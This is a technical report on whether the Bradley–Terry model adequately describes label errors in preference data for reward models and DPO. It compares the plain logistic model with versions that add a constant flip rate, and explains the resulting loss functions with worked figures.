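# The Bradley–Terry model as a noise model: label errors near ties, added flip rates and reward scale

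## Reward gaps, comparison labels and the Bradley–Terry model

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a number, the reward, to a language model's response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human judgments, then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. The judgments are usually comparisons because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, people find it far easier to state a preference than to give a calibrated score.

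Comparisons are noisy because two people, or one person on two different days, may choose differently from the same pair of responses. Researchers usually turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between the two rewards, so it already implies how often labels will be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether this describes label errors adequately.

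### Where the labels come from

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) briefly describes the standard procedure for collecting comparisons. Developers take a language model that has already had some supervised training and sample two responses from it for each prompt. A human labeler picks one, and the developers keep the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response as a triplet. A second language model can do the labeling instead, and some developers deliberately pair responses from a "good" generator with responses from a "bad" one.

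Many datasets hold one label per pair, but others, such as MultiPref and HelpSteer2, hold labels from several annotators. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a substantial fraction of pairs in such datasets receive split votes. Developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. The alternative is a soft label, the fraction of annotators who preferred the first response.

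### The Bradley–Terry probability

Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and let Δ = r₁ − r₂ be the reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model

P(first response preferred) = σ(Δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap equals the log-odds that the first response wins, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability of winning. A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half. A gap of 2 gives about 0.88, or odds of 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. A comparison with a small gap is a near tie. At a gap of 0.1, the first response wins only 52.5% of the time.

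To fit the rewards, developers maximise the log-likelihood of the labels. Write C = 1 if the labeler preferred the first response and C = 0 otherwise. Each comparison then contributes

C log σ(Δ) + (1 − C) log(1 − σ(Δ)),

and training adjusts the network to make the sum over all comparisons as large as possible. Most code minimises the negative of this sum, which for a single triplet is −log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected). A label that agrees with a gap of 2 costs 0.13 on this measure, and a label that contradicts it costs 2.13. The contradicting label is expensive but not impossible, since the model already expects about 12 such labels in every 100 at that gap.

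The Bradley–Terry model can fit any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a single pair, because some reward gap corresponds to it, but the model restricts how the probabilities for different pairs relate. If response A beats B with probability 0.73 (a gap of 1) and B beats C with probability 0.73, then A must beat C with probability σ(2), or 0.88, because gaps add. Pukdee and colleagues state the general condition that, for every pair in the data, the probability of choosing A over B divided by the probability of choosing B over A must equal h(A)/h(B) for some positive function h of the prompt and one response. They also prove that, where this condition fails, training on unlimited data finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the true choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. Training therefore targets the probability of each choice, and a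 minority label counts as evidence about that probability.

### The logistic curve from noisy utilities

One justification for this curve comes from discrete choice theory, the branch of economics that models how people pick among options. Suppose that a labeler comparing two responses perceives a utility for each, equal to its reward plus a random disturbance, and picks the response with the higher perceived utility. The perceived utilities are U₁ = r₁ + e₁ and U₂ = r₂ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell shape for which P(e ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)).

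The derivation takes three steps.

1. Hold e₁ at a value t. The first response wins if e₂ < t + Δ, which has probability exp(−e^(−(t+Δ))).
2. Average this over all values of t, weighting each by the Gumbel density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)).
3. Substitute u = e^(−t). The average becomes the integral of exp(−u(1 + e^(−Δ))) over u from 0 to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), or σ(Δ).

Train (2009), in *Logit*, traces the formula to Luce, who derived it in 1959 from axioms about choice probabilities, without assuming a noise distribution. Marley later showed that extreme-value (Gumbel) noise leads to the formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974. Pairwise comparisons need only the weaker assumption that the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution. The proof in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* starts from that assumption.

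The idea of noisy perception predates the Bradley–Terry model. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed that a specimen of handwriting, for example, gives a person a somewhat different impression of excellence each time they look at it, and that these impressions follow a normal distribution. In his simplest case, the impressions of all specimens have the same standard deviation and are uncorrelated. With that standard deviation as the unit, the probability of preferring the first of two specimens is Φ(Δ/√2), where Δ is the difference between their mean impressions and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

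Both σ and Thurstone's curve are link functions, which convert a reward gap into a choice probability. At a gap of 1, the logistic link gives 0.73 and Thurstone's gives 0.76. Part of that difference comes from units, because the noise in a Bradley–Terry comparison has a standard deviation of about 1.81, against 1.41 in Thurstone's. With a standard deviation of 1.81, the normal curve gives 0.71 at a gap of 1 and 0.986 at a gap of 4, where the logistic gives 0.73 and 0.982. The two curves are then hard to tell apart by eye, though the normal curve approaches certainty faster at very large gaps.

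### The level and the unit of reward

Adding 100 to the rewards of both responses has no observable effect, because Δ stays the same. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a software manual, cites Train for the general rule that only differences in utility matter. For language models, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because labelers compare responses to the same prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, exploits exactly this freedom. DPO uses the same triplets but trains the language model on them directly, with no separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF objective, in which the language model π should earn high reward without drifting far from a reference model π_ref. A coefficient β sets the price of drifting, which the objective measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models.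 The best possible π multiplies the reference probability of each response y to prompt x by e^(r(x,y)/β) and then divides by a constant Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is intractable, but it is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the gap. The remaining term, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is the implicit reward. DPO puts the difference of two implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so anything true of label errors as a function of Δ also applies to DPO. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the gap is 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, and the predicted probability of the label is 0.53.

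Comparisons alone cannot determine the unit of reward. If the Gumbel noise has an adjustable scale s, with s = 1 for the standard distribution, the derivation above gives a preference probability of σ(Δ/s). A gap of 2 with s = 1 and a gap of 4 with s = 2 both give 0.88, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Modelers therefore set s = 1 by convention, which measures reward in units of the noise scale. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* uses the inverse quantity μ = 1/s and notes that the data determine only the product of μ and the utility coefficients. It also warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot reveal it. As μ falls toward zero, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1/2, and as μ grows without limit, it approaches 1.

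SAS gives the same account of scale, again following Train, and puts the variance of each utility's disturbance at π²/6. Fillmore-Patrick (2024), in *The Logit Model Measurement Problem*, uses π²/3 for the single error term in a binary model, which is also the variance of the difference between two such disturbances. She explains that the analyst has to assume this number, since estimating it would require observing the latent variable. She concludes that a logit model cannot measure a hidden trait, because its coefficients change whenever the amount of unexplained variation changes. Even without going that far, one can accept that the gaps in a reward model depend on the noise in its labels. Suppose careful annotators and hurried ones judge the same pair, the true difference in quality is the same for both groups, and the hurried group's noise has twice the scale. If the careful group's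 labels, fitted separately, give a gap of 2, the hurried group's labels give a gap of 1. Reward scale is the size of these gaps in units of choice noise, and a larger reward scale means more consistent choices.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable when no two of its values give the same distribution of observable data. A larger sample cannot make an unidentifiable parameter identifiable. The absolute level of reward is not identifiable, because rewards of 3 and 1 predict the same labels as rewards of 103 and 101. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models that, like Thurstone's, give every response its own mean and standard deviation. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. They note that in the Bradley–Terry model, where the noise distribution is fixed in advance, the reward is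 identifiable up to an additive constant. This result depends on the fixed noise distribution, so adding another unknown source of noise would require a new argument.

### Three things that people call noise

Nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula depends on where the randomness comes from, and the literature uses "noise" for at least three different things.

A slip is a label that differs from the annotator's own preference at that moment. For example, the annotator may prefer the first response but click on the second, or mix up which response is which.

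Inconsistency over time is a change in the observer's own impression. In Thurstone's original case, a single observer judges the same pair many times and does not always give the same answer.

Disagreement is a difference between annotators, each of whom may judge consistently. For example, one may like brief answers and another thorough ones. Thurstone extended his law to groups in which each judge compares each pair once, but he saw that this required the extra assumption that impressions are normally distributed across the group. He thought this assumption safe only where judges do not split into camps that favor or dislike certain features of a specimen. Annotators comparing language model responses may well split in this way.

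All three can produce the same proportion of labels. If 70% of labels favor the first response in a pair, it may be that 70% of annotators always prefer it and 30% never do, that every annotator prefers it on 70% of occasions, or that everyone always prefers it and 30% of the clicks are slips (a high rate, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). With one label from each annotator, the proportion is 0.7 in every case, and the matching Bradley–Terry gap is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Fang and colleagues object that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the reward gap, so a contested pair looks the same as a pair of nearly equal quality.

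In this report, "error" therefore means any label that contradicts the sign of the reward gap, whatever its cause. In the example, the gap is positive, so the 30% of labels that favor the second response are errors, including any from annotators who sincerely and consistently preferred it. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of an error is σ(−|Δ|), the implicit error rate, which shrinks toward zero as the gap widens.

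Some researchers add a second stage, in which the annotator's Bradley–Terry choice is reversed with probability ε, called the flip rate. If the annotator would choose the first response 90 times in 100 and ε is 0.1, on average 9 of those 90 labels and 1 of the other 10 are reversed, so 82 labels favor the first response. Thurstone had noticed that a person's report might differ from their judgment. His law assumes that people always report the sign of the difference they perceive, which he thought "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences. He expected that only rather refined experiments could isolate the effect, and ignored it.

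The question of whether σ(Δ) describes all the error in the labels or the model needs a further term, ε, is harder to ignore when the labels train a reward model. If slips become rarer as the reward gap widens, as other errors do, σ(Δ) may already account for them, and a separate ε would count them twice. But an annotator could confuse the two responses as easily on an obvious pair as on a close one, and errors would then persist at gaps where Bradley–Terry predicts almost none.

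## The view that the logistic curve already covers errors near ties

Annotators make more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones. The Bradley–Terry model already predicts this, so the simplest way to handle label noise is to use the model without an added flip rate.

### The implicit error rate

When Δ is positive, a label is an error if it favors the second response, which happens with probability 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ). When Δ is negative, a label is an error if it favors the first response, which happens with probability σ(Δ). Both cases give σ(−|Δ|). At a gap of exactly 0, neither response is better, so the 50% in the first row below is the limit of the error rate as the gap shrinks to 0.

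| Reward gap | Implicit error rate | Error rate after doubling every reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |

Close to a tie, the error rate falls by about 2.5 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in the reward gap. Beyond a gap of about 3, the error rate falls by a factor of roughly 2.7 with each additional unit.

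Adding a flip rate ε would change very little near ties. If annotators choose the better response 52.5% of the time (a reward gap of 0.1) and ε is 0.1, the share of correct labels drops only to 52.0%. Frequent errors on close pairs are therefore not a reason to add ε, which almost exclusively affects pairs with wide gaps.

The model needs no separate symbol for noise because the scale of the rewards already sets the error rate, as the last column of the table shows. Doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and cuts the error rate from 26.9% to 11.9%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the noise scale, which divides every gap, as an adjustable temperature. Doubling the temperature, for example, lowers the share of correct labels on a pair from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1).

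The error rate of a whole dataset is the average of σ(−|Δ|) over its pairs, so it depends on how widely the gaps are spread. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calculates the effect for responses whose rewards follow a normal distribution. Annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly if the gaps have a standard deviation of 1 in units of the noise scale, and 77.8% if it is 2. (The paper gives these figures for the spread of individual rewards, but its formula yields them only for the spread of the gaps.) More careful annotators and more varied responses raise accuracy in the same way, so an overall error rate of a third might come from careless annotators or from pairs that are hard to separate.

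### Simulated annotators

Researchers who need labels with a known amount of noise often generate them from this curve. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of the same work, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) assume that annotators find it harder to tell two responses apart when their true scores are similar. Formally, they assume only that the probability of a correct label rises with the size of the score gap, |Δ|. For their experiments, they set that probability to σ(β|Δ|), where β measures the annotator's ability and is unrelated to the β in DPO. Labels are random at β = 0 and become nearly perfect as β grows. The researchers took the true scores from an existing reward model. Between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong for values of β from 0.5 to 10.

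This is the Bradley–Terry model with every reward multiplied by β. A reward model trained on such labels with the usual loss can match their probabilities by learning βr instead of r, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the logistic curve without rescaling. They study how much a language model can gain from a reward model as the number of training comparisons grows. In place of annotators, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to score 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. In the noiseless runs, the label always favored the response with the higher score. In the noisy runs, they drew each label once from σ(Δ), and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The error rate would be the same if every gap were 0.68. They predicted that the gain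 would grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model they trained, a fit of this form explained about 95% of the variation in the noisy runs, compared with 99% in the noiseless ones.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, apply the idea to comparisons between preferences. An annotator looks at two preferences, say A over B and C over D, and reports which is stronger, so the relevant gap is the difference between two reward gaps. They simulate annotators who struggle when the two preferences are similar in strength by dividing this difference by a temperature and passing it through σ. Raising the temperature from 1 to 16 left accuracy and win rates roughly stable or slightly higher, which they take as evidence of robustness to annotator noise.

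They describe the errors as falling mostly on close cases, but a temperature of 16 spreads them much further. At a difference of 4, the error rate rises from 1.8% to 43.8%. A wrong label in this experiment also does limited damage, because it only misreports which of two preferences is stronger. Whichever preference it picks, the training data still record the better response in that pair as better.

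All these simulations match the noise to the training loss, or nearly so. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward belongs to the class of reward functions being fitted, the lowest average logistic loss that a single function in that class can reach equals the loss from fitting each pair separately. The noise then slows learning, since more labels are needed to average it out, but it doesn't pull the fitted rewards toward a wrong answer. So an experiment on such labels can measure how much data a method needs, but it can't show what happens when the noise has a different shape.

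The labels of Aouad and colleagues are wrong 33.6% of the time overall, but only 1.8% of the time on pairs with a gap of 4. If the same number of errors fell on pairs at random, regardless of the gap, about a third of the labels on those easy pairs would be wrong. A method could do well on the first dataset and badly on the second. In one of their two tests, Chittepu and colleagues reversed labels at random with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the win rates of both versions of their method tended to fall as the noise increased. The two tests used different amounts of noise, so the contrast between their results is only suggestive.

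Changing the curve slightly is also a weak test. *ABC-Align* (2026) adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each gap and records the sign of the result. This is Thurstone's model apart from the units, so errors again cluster near ties. The paper describes about 30% of its pairs as ambiguous, meaning that noise could change the label. But by a rough calculation from its settings, noise would change only about 2.5% of labels, because the simulated rewards are so spread out.

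### What near ties contribute to training

Maximum likelihood keeps near ties in the fit, even though their labels are almost coin flips. The derivative of a comparison's log-likelihood with respect to its gap Δ is C − σ(Δ), where C is the label, 1 or 0 as before. At a fitted gap of 0, the derivative is 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the label, so evenly split labels cancel and the gap stays near zero. At a fitted gap of 4, the derivative is only 0.018 for a label that agrees with the gap, but −0.982 for one that disagrees. A few accidental clicks on obvious pairs can therefore shrink large gaps considerably.

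Fisher information measures how precisely a label determines the gap, on average. For one Bradley–Terry comparison, it is the mean square of the derivative above, which equals σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). It is 0.25 at a tie, 0.197 at a gap of 1, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. If annotators labeled one pair 100 times, the standard error of its estimated gap would be 0.2 at a tie and about 0.75 at a gap of 4.

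Sun and colleagues reach a related conclusion from their bound on the error of a fitted reward model. When the choice probability is p, a small error in p produces an error 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the reward gap. An error of 0.01 in p therefore changes the estimated gap by 0.04 at a tie and by about 0.57 at a gap of 4. They advise comparing responses that are relatively close in reward.

Near a tie, a single label is still a poor guide to which response is better. An estimate that puts the gap between −0.2 and 0.2 is fairly precise but doesn't determine its sign. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that distinguishing a gap of δ from −δ takes on the order of 1/δ² labels when the noise scale is 1. By direct calculation, a majority vote needs about 1,080 labels to pick the better response 95% of the time at a gap of 0.1, and 11 labels at a gap of 1.

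Most reward models train on each pair only once, and they combine evidence from different pairs through shared weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, calculate how much information a comparison gives about those weights when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it is in the final layer of a typical reward model. With one feature, the information is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) multiplied by the square of the difference in that feature. With several features, the same factor multiplies a matrix built from the feature differences.

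A near tie between two almost identical responses gives the model very little information, because their features hardly differ. A near tie is most useful when the responses differ a great deal in ways that balance out, for example when one is more accurate and the other much clearer. With only one feature, no such balancing is possible, and the information about its weight peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Shen and colleagues point out that a very uneven match, such as a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, also reveals little about either player. They compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label, and two rules from classical experimental design gave the strongest and most stable results.

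So there is a case for keeping near ties, but it holds only under certain conditions. Annotation budgets matter too, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that labels on overly similar pairs may be noisy and expensive.

### What the plain model commits its holder to

Without an added flip rate, the implicit error rate approaches zero as the reward gap grows. It is 0.25% at a gap of 6 and about 1 in 22,000 at a gap of 10. This is only realistic if annotators almost never make mistakes when the gap is wide, which repeated labels and gold labels can test.

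A defender of this view can attribute some errors on apparently obvious pairs to reward gaps that are smaller than they look. If annotators get such a pair wrong 5% of the time, the model matches that error rate exactly with a gap of log 19, or about 2.94.

This defense conflicts with the plain model's other assumption, that log-odds add across three responses. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. Each result has odds of 19 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C with odds of 361 to 1, an error rate of 0.28%. If the 5% comes from annotators who click the wrong button on one pair in twenty, whatever the pair, they will also get A against C wrong 5% of the time, about 18 times as often as the model predicts. No choice of rewards for the three responses can fit all three rates.

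Xing's condition for an exact Bradley–Terry fit is that the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Multiplying all the log-odds by the same number keeps those sums at zero, so annotators who are equally inattentive on every pair only shrink the reward scale.

Inattention that varies between pairs is more damaging. Xing is particularly concerned about responses that are fluent but subtly misleading. The true difference in quality may be large, but if annotators miss it, their labels split almost evenly and the fitted Bradley–Terry model scores the pair as a near tie.

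The fitted ranking can then be wrong even when every majority is right. Suppose A is the best of three responses and C the worst, but A's advantages are hard to notice. Annotators prefer A to B 52.5% of the time and A to C 62% of the time, but B is plainly better than C, so they prefer B to C 88% of the time. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins. Per 100 labels on each pair, A has 114.5 wins and B has 135.5, so the fit ranks B first. Xing constructs an example with the same reversal and reports that human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, violate the loop condition by more than sampling noise would explain.

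The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for the general complaint that annotators are noisy, because it represents noisier annotators as smaller reward gaps. It doesn't require individual annotators to be inconsistent. In the longer version of their paper, Sun and colleagues derive the logistic curve from annotators who each have a fixed bias toward or against every response, with all the randomness coming from which annotator receives the pair. Thurstone's caution about judges who split into camps applies to this derivation too. Still, a critic of the model has to show that errors persist on pairs with wide gaps, or that pairs with the same gap have different error rates. A high overall error rate or disagreement among annotators is not in itself evidence against the model.

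## The view that a constant flip rate must be added

Critics of the plain Bradley–Terry model think some label errors are unrelated to how close the two responses are in quality. If annotators click the wrong button or stop reading as often when the gap is wide as when it is narrow, no choice of reward scale can reproduce the errors, and the model needs a constant flip rate.

### The formula and its error floor

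On this view, the flip rate ε is below one half and the same for every pair. A label can favor the first response in two ways. Either the annotator chose that response and no flip followed, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or the annotator chose the other response and a flip reversed the label, which has probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). The sum is

q(Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

The error rate has the same form, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−|Δ|).

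| Reward gap | Error rate, plain Bradley–Terry | Error rate, ε = 0.05 | Error rate, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 10.5% |

Flips have little effect on the error rate near a tie because they correct nearly as many labels as they make wrong. As the gap widens, there are fewer wrong choices to correct, and the increase in the error rate approaches ε. In 1,000 labels at a gap of 5, the plain model predicts about 7 errors, while the model with ε = 0.1 predicts about 105. The error floor, which is the error rate that remains at very large gaps, is zero under plain Bradley–Terry and ε with the added flip rate.

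A constant flip rate also lets the model fit the errors of the annotators who click the wrong button on one pair in twenty, which no choice of Bradley–Terry rewards could fit alone. With ε = 0.05 and reward gaps of 6 between A and B and between B and C, the model predicts error rates of 5.2% for each of those pairs and 5.0% for A against C.

A drawback of the added flip rate is that the reward gap no longer equals the log-odds of the labels. With ε = 0.1, the log-odds can't exceed log 9, or about 2.2, however far apart the rewards are. The better response gets 89.5% of the labels at a gap of 5 and 90.0% at a gap of 10, so it is hard to estimate the size of a large gap from the labels.

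### Lapses, trembles and random answers

Psychologists who study perception have long used a term of this kind. In a typical experiment, an observer reports whether the left or right light is brighter, and the researcher plots the share of "right" answers against the difference in brightness. Observers sometimes blink or lose concentration and get even an easy trial wrong, which researchers call a lapse. *The Psychometric Function* (Wichmann and Hill, 2001) uses curves of the form γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x), where F rises from 0 to 1 with the stimulus x, λ is the lapse rate and γ sets the lower end of the curve. Setting γ = λ = ε, F = σ and x = Δ gives q(Δ).

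Their simulations showed that fixing λ at zero when observers do lapse can badly bias estimates of the curve's slope. That slope corresponds to reward scale, so the same mistake would distort the size of reward gaps. Prins (2012), in *The Psychometric Function: The Lapse Rate Revisited*, confirmed the problem but found that a systematic bias remained when he let the lapse rate vary as Wichmann and Hill had recommended.

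Economists call such a slip a tremble. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed that people choosing between gambles have definite preferences and depart from them with the same probability on every choice. Their model has a flip rate but no Bradley–Terry stage, so errors are no more common in close choices. Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the Presence of a Tremble in Economic Experiments*, allowed for a tremble in addition to ordinary choice noise and tested whether its probability was zero. In statistics, Copas (1988), in *Binary Regression Models for Contaminated Data*, considered records of 0s and 1s in which each value has a small chance of appearing as the other. With a logistic curve, his formula is q(Δ).

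The idea reached deep reinforcement learning with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query. The researchers assumed that a person answers uniformly at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make errors at a constant rate that doesn't fall to zero when the difference in reward is extreme. Half of the random answers match what the person would have chosen, so the choice probability is 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, which is the flip formula with ε = 0.05.

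They listed this assumption among several modifications that had helped in early experiments, but, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out, they didn't explain how they chose 10%. An appendix to the 2022 paper instead estimates the probability of a random answer from the preference data.

Researchers also use constant flips to simulate annotators. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes a simulated teacher that makes a noisy choice and then reverses it with probability ε. Kim and Choi (2026) still use this design in *To Go Far, Go Together*. They train simulated robots for users with different tastes, and in their noisy condition they draw each label from a logistic curve and then flip it with probability 0.1.

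Kim and Choi nevertheless fit their reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and report training each one until it agreed with noiseless labels on at least 90% of held-out pairs. So a plain fit can still rank most pairs correctly when one label in ten is flipped, because a constant flip rate below one half shrinks the majority on every pair without reversing it. But developers who work with human annotators have no noiseless labels, so they can't use this test to decide when to stop training.

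### One wrong label on an easy pair

The strongest argument for adding a constant flip rate ε is that it limits how much a single mistaken label can add to the training loss. Suppose a reward model has correctly learned a gap of 8 between a good answer and a useless one, and an annotator accidentally clicks on the useless one. The plain Bradley–Terry model gives that label a probability of about 1 in 3,000, so it adds 8.0 to the loss. With ε = 0.05, the probability is about 1 in 20 and the label adds 3.0. The loss from one label never exceeds −log ε, however wide the gap.

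The difference in the gradient is larger. Let u be the reward of the response that the label favors minus the reward of the other response, so u = −8 for the slip. The gradient weight of a label is the rate at which its loss falls as u increases. Under the plain model it is σ(−u), which for the slip is almost exactly 1. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, show that adding flips to the likelihood multiplies this weight by

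(1 − 2ε)σ(u) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u)).

With ε = 0.05 and u = −8, the multiplier is 0.006, so the slip has almost no effect on the rewards.

If we treat the flips as random answers, as Christiano and colleagues do, the multiplier is the probability, given the label and the current rewards, that the annotator made a real choice instead of answering at random. A label for the useless answer has only a 0.6% chance of coming from a real choice, so training gives it correspondingly little weight.

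Under the plain model, it takes about 2,980 correct labels to hold the gap at 8 against one slip, because each correct label has a gradient weight of only 0.0003 at that gap. With ε = 0.05, it takes 19. Because pairs share model weights, slips under the plain model can also shrink the gaps of pairs that nobody mislabeled.

A contradicting label keeps much of its gradient weight on closer pairs. With ε = 0.05, the weight is 0.45 at a tie, peaks at 0.63 at a gap of about 1.5, and falls to 0.24 at a gap of 4.

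This protection also discounts correct labels when the rewards are wrong. If a reward model has a gap of 8 in the wrong direction, the labels that could correct it are treated as slips and have almost no effect. The plain loss doesn't have this problem, since a contradicting label's gradient weight approaches 1 as the gap grows. The risk is small at the start of training, when gaps are near zero, but greater when training starts from an existing reward model that already has large gaps in the wrong direction for some responses.

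### Three losses built on the same flip rate

Three training losses use ε and are easy to confuse. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares them for DPO, but all three work equally well with a separate reward model. As before, u is the reward gap in the direction of the recorded label.

The flip likelihood follows directly from the formula for q. Its loss is

−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u)).

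Label smoothing gives each label a target of 1 − ε instead of 1:

−(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u).

Mitchell (2023) applied this to DPO in *A Note on DPO with Noisy Preferences*, under the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the smoothed loss from the flip likelihood. The logarithm of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logarithms, so the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the flip loss. However, the two losses reach their minima at different points.

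Chowdhury and colleagues propose a third loss, robust DPO or rDPO, which changes the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

[−(1 − ε) log σ(u) + ε log σ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε).

They designed it so that the effects of the flips cancel on average. Let L be the plain loss for the label before any flip and L′ the plain loss for the opposite label.

1. With probability 1 − ε there is no flip, and the rDPO loss is ((1 − ε)L − εL′)/(1 − 2ε).
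2. With probability ε there is a flip, and the rDPO loss is ((1 − ε)L′ − εL)/(1 − 2ε).
3. In the average of the two, the L′ terms cancel and L has the coefficient ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

The average is therefore L, the loss that clean labels would have given.

Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair favor the first response, and ε is 0.1. Plain Bradley–Terry sets σ(Δ) to 0.7, so the reward gap Δ is 0.85. For cDPO, the average target is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the gap, log(0.66/0.34), is also 0.66. Under the flip likelihood, 0.1 + 0.8σ(Δ) = 0.7, so σ(Δ) is 0.75 and the gap is log 3, or 1.10. For rDPO, the average weight on log σ(Δ) is (0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3)/0.8 = 0.75, so the gap is again 1.10.

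| Labels favoring the first response | Plain Bradley–Terry gap | cDPO gap | Flip likelihood and rDPO gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 1.27 | 2.71 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | no finite value |

Smoothing shrinks the rewards and correction stretches them, although near ties both roughly multiply the rewards by a constant. The cDPO target of 0.66 is the share that would result from flipping each noisy label again with probability 0.1, so cDPO shifts the target in the wrong direction to correct for flips.

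Smoothing may still be useful even if no label is wrong, because it guards against overfitting. When each pair has a single label, a large network can keep lowering the plain loss by widening the gap without limit. With cDPO, the loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1.

Chowdhury and colleagues criticize both cDPO and the flip likelihood as biased, because neither loss equals the clean loss on average. This bias matters less than it seems for the flip likelihood, because the result depends on where the loss has its minimum, and with the right ε and enough labels the flip likelihood gives the same gap as rDPO. The two can differ when no rewards fit the clean choice probabilities exactly, because rDPO still targets the fit that clean labels would have produced, while the flip likelihood may give a different one.

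A slip produces very different gradients under the two losses. The table gives gradient weights at a gap of 8 with ε = 0.05. A positive weight moves the gap in the direction of the label.

| Loss | Label that agrees with the gap | Label that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| Flip likelihood | 0.0003 | 0.006 |
| cDPO | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| rDPO | 0.056 | 1.06 |

Under rDPO, a slip has slightly more effect than under the plain model. Balancing it takes 19 correct labels, as with the flip likelihood, but only because each correct label keeps a weight of about 0.056 however wide the gap already is. The argument about one wrong label on an easy pair therefore supports the flip likelihood and not the other two. At this gap, the rDPO loss is 8.44 for a slip and −0.44 for a correct label, and these values give the right result only when averaged over many labels.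 The loss has no minimum for a single label, so a flexible network that sees one label per pair can lower it forever by widening the gaps.

Both corrected losses are also sensitive to ε when annotators largely agree. For a pair with 85% agreement, the fitted gap is 1.73 with ε = 0, 2.08 with ε = 0.05, 2.71 with ε = 0.1 and 4.26 with ε = 0.14. At ε = 0.15 and above, no finite gap fits. Slightly overestimating the flip rate can therefore greatly widen the largest gaps. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

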